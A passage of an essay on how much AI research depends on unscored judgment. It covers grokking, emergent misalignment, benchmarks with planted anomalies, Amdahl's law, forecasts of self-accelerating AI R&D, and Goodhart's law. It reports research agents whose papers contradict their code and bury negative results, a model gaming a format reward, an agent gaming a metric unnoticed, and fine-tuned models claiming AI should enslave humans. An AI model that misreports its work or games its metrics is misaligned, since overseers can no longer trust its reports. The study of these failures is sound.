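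The team can measure the spread between seeds, as the best experts in *TasteVal* did, and it knows what a run costs. But it can't get the 8% starting probability of a real effect or the $150,000 value of the discovery from any score. If the team had started at 4% for a real effect and 64% for noise, a high result on the repeat run would have raised the probability of a real effect to only 9%, too low to justify the checks. The checks would also not be justified if the discovery were worth half as much. Records of past anomalies would help a little, because the team could see how often the cause was a bug, but it couldn't learn from them how many ignored anomalies were real.

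Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one can also mislead. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that it can hide the need for a new explanation when every explanation on the list predicts the data poorly. The four readings are broad enough to cover almost anything, but the specific explanations behind them are not. Ruling out leaked questions and terse answers wouldn't show that chess teaches calculation, since there may be a bug the team hasn't thought of.

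### Grokking and double descent

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes small networks that suddenly start to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples. The team at OpenAI saw this anomaly only because they forgot to stop a run. They were teaching a network clock arithmetic, with 97 hours on the clock, and it had memorised the sums it saw but did badly on new ones. Researchers normally stop at that point because they expect further training to make things worse. This run continued, and the network became accurate on sums it had never seen.

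Alethea Power, who led the team, said "And by lucky, I mean forgetful" in a 2022 talk quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) also describes how Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards accidentally left experiments running for days instead of hours.

Automatic testing revealed the unexpected accuracy, but no earlier score had justified the extra days of training. If the team had stopped at the usual time, it would have seen nothing odd. Noise was easy to rule out, because guessing gets about one sum in 97 right. The team then found the same effect with other tasks and networks. Later, Neel Nanda analyzed a simpler network that had grokked and found that it placed the numbers on a circle and added them using trigonometry. This is strong evidence of a real effect,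 because a network that had only seen leaked answers would not need a general method.

Double descent has been harder to interpret. Classical statistics predicts that as models get bigger, their errors on new data fall and then rise. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that for some models the errors then fall again. Five years later, as MIT Technology Review reports, Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that the second fall is an artefact of measuring a model's complexity by its number of parameters, as Belkin's team had done. Curth's team found that adding parameters sometimes makes a model less complex. With a different measure, large models might fit classical statistics. More runs wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about how to measure complexity.

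### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a more recent anomaly while researching something else. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans in response to questions unrelated to code.

The team had trained these models to find out whether a model can describe habits it picked up in training. According to *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, a first-person account by a member of the team, the insecure-code experiment was in a backlog of failed experiments. The team had already submitted a paper on the earlier project and could have published it straight away, but they decided to strengthen it with more experiments. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the researchers then asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100,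 and it answered 15. They next asked it to rate its own alignment, roughly how well its values match human ones, and it answered 40. Owain Evans, who worked on the project, recalled that this made them think the model might really be misaligned.

The first-person account calls the team very lucky, because the discovery took several separate steps, any of which could easily not have happened. The prior for a real effect would also have been low. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't aware of any theory that had predicted this kind of generalisation. But the first follow-up took little work, since the team already had the model and only had to ask it another question.

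The answer of 40 could easily have been an artefact, because a model trained on bad code might just learn to give itself low ratings. The team therefore had to look at behaviour and use controls. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. If fine-tuning in general had damaged the model, secure code should have done so too. Another possibility was that the training had only removed the model's safeguards, as a jailbreak does. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to be jailbroken complied but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with other kinds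 of training, which makes it very unlikely that a bug in the first team's code caused it.

### What AI agents do with their own results

Researchers can interpret an anomaly only if the experiments are good enough to show it and the write-up reports it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics, then checked each paper against its code and logs.

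| Agent | Paper contradicts its code or logs | Underpowered experiments | Work departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% | 33% |

"Underpowered" experiments include those that use one seed, one small dataset or one model size where a proper comparison needs several. An agent that runs a single seed can't tell noise from a real effect. Contradictions between a paper's numbers and its logs are worse, because readers never see whatever was odd in the logs. On better hardware, Codex's average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

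These problems were hard to see from the papers alone. An automated reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, against 5.42 for human conference submissions. Nobody audited the human papers' code and logs in the same way, so it's unclear how many would have failed. The agents tested are also several releases old.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, found that agents often judged their results correctly but didn't act on those judgments. They reported success while burying negative results in 78% of the analyses, and left contradictory evidence unaddressed in 61%. This failure to act may be easier to fix than poor judgment, because a separate program could block a paper until the agent has dealt with the problems the agent itself found.

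### Tests with planted anomalies

Researchers can also plant an anomaly so that they know the right answer. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, hid a narrow peak in an otherwise smooth curve. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find the equation behind the data, choosing two new measurement points in each of 12 rounds. The peak covered 7% of one variable's range, and the starting data missed it. Random choices would hit the peak in 82% of trials. Sonnet 5.5 hit it in 19 of 32 trials (59%), and GPT-6.1-Sol hit it in one.

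GPT-6.1-Sol mostly measured where its best equations disagreed, which is a standard way to choose experiments. But those equations were all smooth curves, and they agreed in the gap where the peak was. Both models also measured mostly at whole numbers, so neither ever found a peak that lay between two whole numbers.

When Sonnet 5.5 did hit the peak, it was more likely to include one in its equation if the measurements stood far above the smooth curve. In a larger set of trials, 32 reached the peak. In 19 of these, a measurement was at least ten standard deviations above the curve, and the model's best equation then included a peak in 16. In the other 13, where the signal was weaker, it included a peak in only 2. The models had no calculator and no hint that the curve might have a hidden feature. Cang didn't test people, who might also have stuck to whole numbers.

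*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real life-science datasets, some with planted faults and some sound, so a model that flags every dataset loses marks. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 86 points out of 100. Common mistakes among the eight models included rejecting sound data, and recognising a limitation but leaving it out of the conclusion. In another part of the benchmark, each model stated what it expected and then saw evidence that contradicted it, so every case was an anomaly for that model. Astra again ranked first, with 73 points.

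*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) took neuroscience papers and sometimes replaced a real result with a plausible fake. Older models, such as o3 and GPT-5, were near chance when asked directly whether a fake was valid. During a longer investigation, they sometimes asked to repeat the study after fewer than half of the fakes. Cui interprets this as judgment worsening under load, but the two figures aren't comparable. A model that was guessing would ask for repeats equally often after fake and genuine results, and these models asked far less often after genuine ones. They could apparently tell the fakes apart to some extent, but were reluctant to ask for repeats.

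Agents may also trust what they remember over the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence in biology tasks and found that agents often kept their original answer. Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy, but only 41% when their answers also had to be grounded in the evidence. Hiding the gene names made agents more responsive to the evidence, so they were able to analyse the data. Keeping the old answer can be reasonable, since a scientist who sees a famous gene's effect reversed should suspect swapped labels, but a good scientist would also report the conflict and check.

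### Proposing the follow-ups

A researcher who notices an anomaly has to think of experiments that would separate the possible explanations. In August 2026, researchers tested seven models on this skill using four AI safety papers. They showed the models each paper's main finding, hid the supporting experiments, and asked for up to 64 proposed experiments. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the seven, also judged whether any proposal matched a hidden experiment, but its own results don't look inflated.

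Together, the models recovered all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another, a follow-up to the emergent misalignment work. The five they missed involved a training technique that the visible part of the paper didn't mention. Newer models weren't clearly better. Sonnet 4.6 recovered slightly more than Fable 5 on every paper, but the differences were within the noise.

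As with *IdeaTaste*, an unmatched proposal may still be good, and several were sensible. The score is also a poor measure of how well a model chooses when only a few checks are possible. On the paper where the models together recovered everything, Fable 5 averaged 4.2 matches out of eight with 64 proposals but only 0.2 with four. The chess team could run only a handful of checks, so it would need the right ones near the top of the list.

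### Scoring surprise

If an anomaly is a departure from expectation, a program could apparently score it by predicting every result and flagging those with the largest prediction errors. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used this idea to make agents explore, by rewarding an agent when it fails to predict what it sees next. The scoring rule is fixed in advance and gives a score immediately, without an expert.

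A measure of surprise doesn't track quality, because pure noise also scores high. If an agent is rewarded for surprise in a maze that contains a television showing random pictures, it can keep earning rewards by watching, since it can never learn to predict the next picture. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this with a simulated television and a button to change the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal. In research, a benchmark whose scores swing by ten points between seeds would have the same effect, since it would keep producing new "anomalies".

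The usual answer, which *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces to work by Schmidhuber in 1991, is to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself:

learning progress = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error earns nothing for watching a noisy television if the error stays at 0.9, but earns 0.7 for exploring a new corridor if the error there falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Measuring this reduction is difficult in practice. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) reported no known feasible way to do it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes one, but still calls robust exploration around such noise an open problem.

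*AutoDiscovery* (2025) applies a similar idea to scientific hypotheses. It measures how much a language model's belief in a hypothesis changes once the model is given the evidence, and searches for hypotheses that produce large changes. In a human study, about two-thirds of the findings that the system rated as surprising also surprised people. One weakness was that the model's starting beliefs stayed fixed during the search. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that experts in neuroscience and social science judged 25% to 30% of the "surprising" hypotheses to follow from earlier discoveries. That work updates the beliefs as evidence comes in, which should remove many of these hypotheses.

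Even a perfect measure of learning progress would count finding a bug as progress. If the chess team found leaked test questions, it would predict its future scores much better, but it would have discovered nothing about chess or arithmetic. The team can also measure progress only after the work, but it has to decide beforehand whether to spend $20,000. Past progress is an unreliable guide to that decision. In the grokking runs, accuracy on new sums stayed poor for a long time before improving, so a rule that stopped training when progress stopped would have ended the experiment too early.

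Surprise scores also apply only to what somebody measures. The smooth curves in Cang's experiment produced no large errors while the agents stayed away from the peak. A program could have flagged the insecure-code model's rating of 40 as unusual, but only after someone thought to ask a model trained on code about its alignment.

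## How much of machine learning progress depends on unscored judgment

Asking the insecure-code model to rate its own alignment took hardly any time compared with training the models and running the controls. But without that unscored step, nobody would have made the discovery, which opened a line of research that other laboratories soon joined.

The "share" of research that depends on judgment can mean the share of researchers' hours spent on judgment, the share of distinct tasks that need it, or the share of progress a team would lose if its judgment were poor.

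Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-person team works 20,000 hours a year. It spends 2,000 of them choosing experiments and interpreting results, and the rest writing, running and fixing code. Of the team's 60 tasks, 15 need unscored judgment. The team has enough computing power for 100 experiments a year, and 10 of them lead to an improvement. If it picked experiments at random from its list of ideas, only 2 would lead to an improvement. Judgment then accounts for 10% of the hours, 25% of the tasks and 80% of the progress.

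Subtracting the 80% lost to poor judgment from 100% doesn't give engineering's share of the progress, because the team would lose all its progress if none of the code ran. The two losses add up to 180%. The 80% also depends on how poor the judgment is. With a mediocre researcher who found 7 improvements a year, the team would lose only 30% of its progress.

The *TasteVal* results from Sherburn and Jaffe allow a rough measurement of this kind. With the same coding agent and computing budget, GPT-4 achieved about 22% of the best experts' improvement over a deliberately weak submission, so replacing the experts' judgment with GPT-4's lost about 78% of the progress. Some of that gap comes from knowledge of published methods, and every attempt had a score available as feedback, so the loss on unscored work could be quite different.

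### Hours

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work, at a time when AI coding assistants were common but agents were still unreliable. The interviewees said high-level planning took relatively little time but was crucial to a project's productivity. They spent much more of the day writing code, debugging and watching training runs.

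Owen also showed them some engineering evaluations under development, such as implementing a more efficient version of a model component or fixing a bug in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight thought that AI able to solve these could automate a significant amount of AI research. Some of their descriptions suggested that such agents might do the work that fills half of researchers' hours. The other half includes reading papers and talking to colleagues as well as judgment, so on this evidence unscored judgment took well under half of the time.

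The eight disagreed a lot about what would happen by 2029. One called a productivity gain of 20% to 50%, equivalent to saving 17% to 33% of the hours, an extremely optimistic upper limit. The two most optimistic expected agents to carry out experiments from a description in ordinary language. About two years later, the coding agent in *TasteVal* could do this. Even the optimists expected automation to stay focused on implementation, and nobody predicted that AI would take over creating hypotheses or analysing results within five years.

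Eight people's recollections are weak evidence of how researchers spend their time, and Owen recommended measuring it in detail as a next step. One participant also warned that the effect of automation could be much larger or smaller than an estimate based on hours. Counting hours gives the same weight to an hour spent choosing the year's project as to one spent reproducing an error message.

### Tasks

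In June 2026, Epoch AI listed over sixty research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work. At 3, it does large chunks, but the person still makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects it. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

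In a coding task rated 3 on this scale, a person still decides what to build and whether the result is acceptable. Some of the field's unscored judgment is therefore part of tasks that most people would call engineering, and a count that included only tasks with names like "choose a research direction" would miss it.

The count also depends on how finely the list's makers divide the work into tasks. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times, and it divided tasks that need taste more finely because people disagree about them. Suppose the invented team's list has 15 judgment tasks out of 60, or 25%. Splitting each of those 15 in two would raise the share to 30 out of 75, or 40%, without changing anyone's work.

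Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and invites others to improve them. It also points out that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. If agents share results directly, for example, nobody needs to write a memo summarising them, and that task drops off the list.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. These results don't show a neat split between engineering that AI can do and judgment that it can't. Owen's interviewees had anticipated some of these results, since they put monitoring among the easier work to automate and weren't sure about engineering for performance.

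### How much can the rest speed up?

Computer designers have long used a formula called Amdahl's law to work out what a partial speed-up is worth. Let s be the share of the original working time that stays as slow as before, and suppose that everything else becomes k times faster. A project that took one unit of time now takes s + (1 − s)/k, so

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If judgment takes 20% of the hours and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the project takes 28% of the original time (20% for judgment and 8% for the rest), a speed-up of about 3.6 times. If the rest took no time, the speed-up would be only 5 times.

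| Share of hours left as before | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The share in this formula is the share of hours spent on judgment, not the share of progress that depends on it. The hypothetical team spends 10% of its time on judgment, so automating the rest of its work could make it up to ten times faster, even though it would lose 80% of its progress if its judgment were poor. Using 80% in the formula would wrongly limit the speedup from automation to 25%.

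Shares of hours also change as soon as automation starts. In the example with s = 0.2 and k = 10, judgment takes 0.20 of the remaining 0.28, or 71% of the working day. A survey taken then would show researchers spending most of their time on judgment, although each project needs no more of it than before. Judgment would also limit further progress, because speeding up the engineering even more could bring at most another 1.4-fold gain.

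The main objection to using Amdahl's law here is that it assumes a team keeps doing the same project in the same way, whereas people shift towards whatever has become easier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a researcher at Anthropic who said that colleagues once left some experiments undone because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now run far more. When a test takes twenty minutes of someone's time, running it can be quicker than arguing about whether it's worth running.

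Anthropic's own figures suggest that this happens on a large scale. Thomas Kwa, whose view others at METR dispute, considered the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work took half of researchers' time before the speed-up, no improvement in coding could more than double their code output. Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code. So either the other work took much less than half of the time, or AI sped it up too, or each decision now comes with a lot more code. The last is quite likely, and the extra code may or may not reflect more experiments.

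Judgment can also get faster. If an agent summarises each batch of results well enough to halve the time a person needs to interpret them, the 0.28 in the example drops to 0.18 and the speed-up rises from 3.6 to 5.6. The agent doesn't need taste to do this, but the person has to trust the summary.

Finally, judgment and computing power can partly replace each other. The invented team gets 10 improvements from 100 well-chosen experiments. With five times the computing power and a careless choice that succeeds only 5% of the time, it would get 25. But few teams have that much spare computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a formula with this kind of trade-off, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

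software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI, and R&D compute is the computing power used to run experiments. In this formula, with R&D compute held fixed, ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 12.6 times as fast. Each extra researcher helps less than the one before, but the speedup has no upper limit, unlike in Amdahl's law. Which formula is more accurate depends on how easily a team can replace careful thought with quick attempts, and nobody has measured that well.

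### Taste as a multiplier in forecasts

The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues built to forecast AI progress, treats research taste as a multiplier on experiments, so doubling taste helps as much as doubling the number of experiments. Taste matters most in the model once AI does all the coding, because faster coding then stops helping and further acceleration depends heavily on how quickly taste improves.

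That could create a feedback loop. Better AI has better taste, so it gets more from each experiment, which produces better AI sooner. But each advance also uses up some of the easy ideas, so the next one takes more work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first step in capability takes 12 months, that each step doubles taste, and that each next step needs 1.5 times as much research. The second step then takes 12 × 1.5/2, or 9 months, and the third takes 6.75. Each step takes three quarters as long as the one before, so even an endless series of them would fit into 48 months. If each step raised taste only 1.3-fold, the second would take almost 14 months and progress would slow down.

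In the model, the accelerating case is called a "taste-only singularity" when better taste alone is enough to cause it. Real progress would eventually run into physical limits, but it could advance far before then.

Until recently, forecasters had to rely on expert judgment to choose how fast taste improves. Sherburn and Jaffe replaced that guess with the *TasteVal* trend, expressed in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks. Since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

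| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With the *TasteVal* trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Sherburn and Jaffe call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the fast trend of the past year continues, and that taste grows as quickly on large clusters of chips as in small experiments on a single chip. They also assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve at the same rate as the part they measured.

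The last assumption, about unscored judgment, could reverse the result. Suppose overall taste is an equally weighted geometric average of skill at experiments and skill at choosing problems. If skill at experiments doubles every 4.6 points and skill at choosing problems doesn't improve, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points. That is slower than the 8 points Kokotajlo had assumed, so the new evidence would push the forecast for superintelligence later instead of earlier. Nobody knows the right weights, and assuming no improvement at all in choosing problems seems too pessimistic. But the jump from 51% to 88% depends a good deal on that skill, which *TasteVal* doesn't measure.

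The estimate of 4.6 points is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's 8, so even a reader who fully trusts *TasteVal* could keep the old setting, though it is near the top of the interval.

Sherburn and Jaffe separately used an economic model, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, of when AI could keep speeding up algorithmic progress by itself. For that to happen in the model, each extra point on the capabilities index has to raise effective research effort by roughly 17%. Cunningham's team estimates the actual figure at about 9%, based on the productivity gains that people report, but this leaves out taste. On the *TasteVal* trend, each point would make experimental computing power go about 16% further.

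With this added, and with AI directing every experiment, progress sustains itself over most of the range Cunningham's team considers plausible for the value of better researchers. If people still receive a third of research spending, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, it doesn't sustain itself at all. So in this model, leaving people in charge of the unscored decisions can prevent a runaway loop if they still account for a large share of spending. A handful of people making a few very important choices would hardly affect the calculation, unless the agents had to wait for them.

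### A few big ideas or many small ones?

Researchers could learn how much judgment contributes to progress if they can trace past gains to particular ideas. If most progress came from small adjustments, patient optimisation against a score could supply most of it, but if it came from a few big ideas, more would depend on who thought of them and who decided to pursue them. One idea that doubles efficiency adds more than ten separate improvements of 5%, which multiply to a gain of 63%.

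By one estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). When they removed well-known innovations one at a time from small models, the combined effects explained less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, to transformers, which process many words at once. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so small experiments understate it.

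This favours the view that a few big ideas matter most. It also shows why a score can be misleading, since a team that ranked innovations by small ablations would have put the most important one far too low. But the transformer did very well on translation benchmarks as soon as it appeared in 2017, so a score helped people recognise it. The unscored judgment was the decision to try a design that dropped the usual word-by-word processing. It's hard to know how much credit that decision deserves, because other teams might have tried the same thing a year later.

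Today's agents seem much better at small improvements than at large ones. In *TasteVal*, models did well by tuning and combining published methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, instead asked agents to find a new technique that would help as much as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The technique, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

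This was a single technique, and Owen and Bye chose it because it had worked. Most human researchers trying to improve training with the same budget probably wouldn't find anything as good either. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same starting point, as *TasteVal* did. The agents also had a measure of performance to aim at, so their failure shows a weakness at invention, not necessarily at unscored judgment. Still, if large innovations drive progress, 15% is a better guide to what agents currently contribute than their success at tuning.

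### Doubled progress at Anthropic

Evidence from inside AI companies is useful because it covers whole research programmes, including the unscored parts. The most detailed example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

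According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

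Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as fast as a year ago, but omits the important qualification "on well-specified tasks". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. A company could double its progress on scored abilities while its models' judgment improved at the old rate, and the index wouldn't show the difference.

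METR's assessment found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although some researchers reported early signs of it. People were therefore still making many of the important decisions. If METR is right that the pace of progress doubled during that time, the need for human judgment hasn't so far kept the speed-up below twofold.

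How close the cap might be depends on how much faster the researchers themselves have become. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that they must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If both used to contribute equally, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

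Better algorithms in turn require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally and that computing power grows no faster than before. The effect of labour then grows with its square root, so labour has to speed up by 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find when people use them up faster, so Cotra suggests the current figure may be about 10.

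Under a strict version of Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work AI can't accelerate used to take at most 10% of the hours, much less than the half that remained in Owen's interviews. If Cotra's estimate is right, AI must also be speeding up a lot of work other than coding, or researchers must have replaced much of their deliberation with quick experiments.

Tadepalli's explanation needs a much smaller speed-up. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes 3.5 times the labour if experimental computing power stays the same, but only twice the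 labour if that computing power also doubles. Under Amdahl's law, work can speed up at most twofold if half of the hours stay as slow as before, so a doubling of labour could already be close to the limit that judgment sets.

Staff surveys seem to support Cotra. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic employees put their personal speed-up from the best internal model at about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately. A researcher who finishes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may well feel many times faster, even if it was the wrong experiment to run.

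Most of the evidence that could settle this question is secret. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR considered whether choosing problems and interpreting results could be a bottleneck, or how it would have recognised one. METR also published no separate estimates for the stages of training, so readers can't compare stages that need a lot of judgment with those that need little.

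### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new model, in October 2026. That month, the company said it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the company's earlier trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

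| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessment | METR, with internal access; Anthropic could redact | The company itself |
| Pace of progress | About twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks | No significant speed-up, though the newest model scored above the earlier trend |
| Role of people | AI makes no highly significant contribution alone to the most important parts of training | A person steers or contributes to about 88% of code changes |
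| Main gap in the evidence on judgment | The analysis of bottlenecks is secret | No figures for how long people spend steering |

Both accounts could be accurate. The companies may use AI differently, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger. Opinions within Google DeepMind may also differ or may have changed. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, in an interview published in late November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

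If AI writes most of a company's code and progress is no faster, human judgment might be holding everything back. But the same thing would happen if writing code had never taken much of the time, if engineers now spend the hours they save reviewing what the agents wrote, or if everyone is waiting for computing power. Each cause would call for a different remedy, and only the first involves research taste.

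The 88% is a share of tasks, in this case code changes, so using it in Amdahl's law requires some estimate of the hours involved. Suppose that 100 code changes used to take four hours each, or 400 hours in total, and that AI now does everything except the human steering that 88 of them need. If a person spends 15 minutes steering each of the 88, the total is 22 hours, about an eighteenth of the original time. If each needs three hours of attention, the total is 264 hours and the work is only about 1.5 times faster. Steering can also range from correcting a file name, which takes little judgment, to realising that the whole change is a bad idea, which takes much more.

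## Replacing judgment with checkable subtasks

If human steering does hold research back, a team can try to need less of it. It could split its unscored work into parts that have scores, give those parts to agents and keep only the decisions that remain. The argument that very little would remain has four premises:

1. Every good research judgment eventually pays off in a measurable result, such as a lower loss or fewer harmful answers.
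2. Someone can obtain or predict that result early and cheaply, using a stand-in such as a small training run.
3. The stand-in still tracks the aim when agents optimise it hard.
4. Choosing stand-ins is rare enough for a few people to do, or models can do that too.

A good choice of problem should affect how well a model works, what it costs or what people do with it, or there would be little reason to call it good. But sometimes nobody can define the measure until someone has made the judgment. For example, researchers could count the insecure-code model's misaligned answers only after someone had thought to ask it about something other than code.

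The best argument for using early results from small runs is that they already predict fairly well. In *DataDecide*, small runs picked the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) explains when prediction can work. Each possible design is a point on a map, and its height is how well it performs. If the heights are random, results from tested points don't help predict the others, and only more testing helps. If the map has hidden structure, a good predictor can replace many tests. Machine learning must have some structure, or small runs would be useless. The objection is that a predictor learns the part of the map that people have explored, at the scales they were able to run. For example, a predictor based on small runs would have underrated the transformer.

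The main reason to think a stand-in for judgment can stay reliable when agents optimise hard for it is that some tests can be hidden from them. If a method developed on four benchmarks also improves results on a fifth that the agents never saw, the gain is probably real. The next subsection explains the objection to this, Goodhart's law.

A small group can choose stand-in measures once and let many others reuse them, as with the 53 tasks used in over 400 data experiments. But a good score on a measure can't reveal that the measure was badly chosen. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent was trying to deceive them. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one contributor gives the example of aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while their autopilots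 did exactly what the specification required. It took outside researchers to ask whether meeting the specification was the right test of safety. Letting a model choose the measure doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to judge the model's choice.

### Goodhart's law

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, encountered Goodhart's law while training a model to compare two research ideas and explain its choice. They rewarded the model for picking the right idea and for using a format with a space for its reasoning. Partway through training, the model stopped reasoning but kept the format, so it still received the format reward. They then penalised answers shorter than 600 characters, and the model began repeating three or four sentences before it answered.

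This version still picked the right idea 73% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Starting with a small set of real explanations from papers produced coherent reasoning. But with a different training algorithm, the explanations shrank again to claims like one idea being "more recent", even though the descriptions had no dates.

Luck causes a milder version of the same problem, since the best-looking of many useless changes will seem better than it is. Testing that change again exposes the error.

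Loopholes are worse, because a second test with the same flaw will reproduce the false gain. Suppose one method in 200 gains 20 points by exploiting a flaw in the score. A researcher who tries ten methods has a 5% chance of including such a method. An agent that tries 150 has a 53% chance, and one that tries 1,000 is almost certain to find one. A score that works well for a person testing a few methods can therefore mislead a program that searches through many.

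*MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can invent machine learning methods, needed a check on model size because agents could otherwise raise their scores by making the model bigger. Such a check only closes a loophole that someone has thought of. People can also miss gaming while it happens. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run by Arcadia Impact in which a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

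### People set the score, agents optimise it

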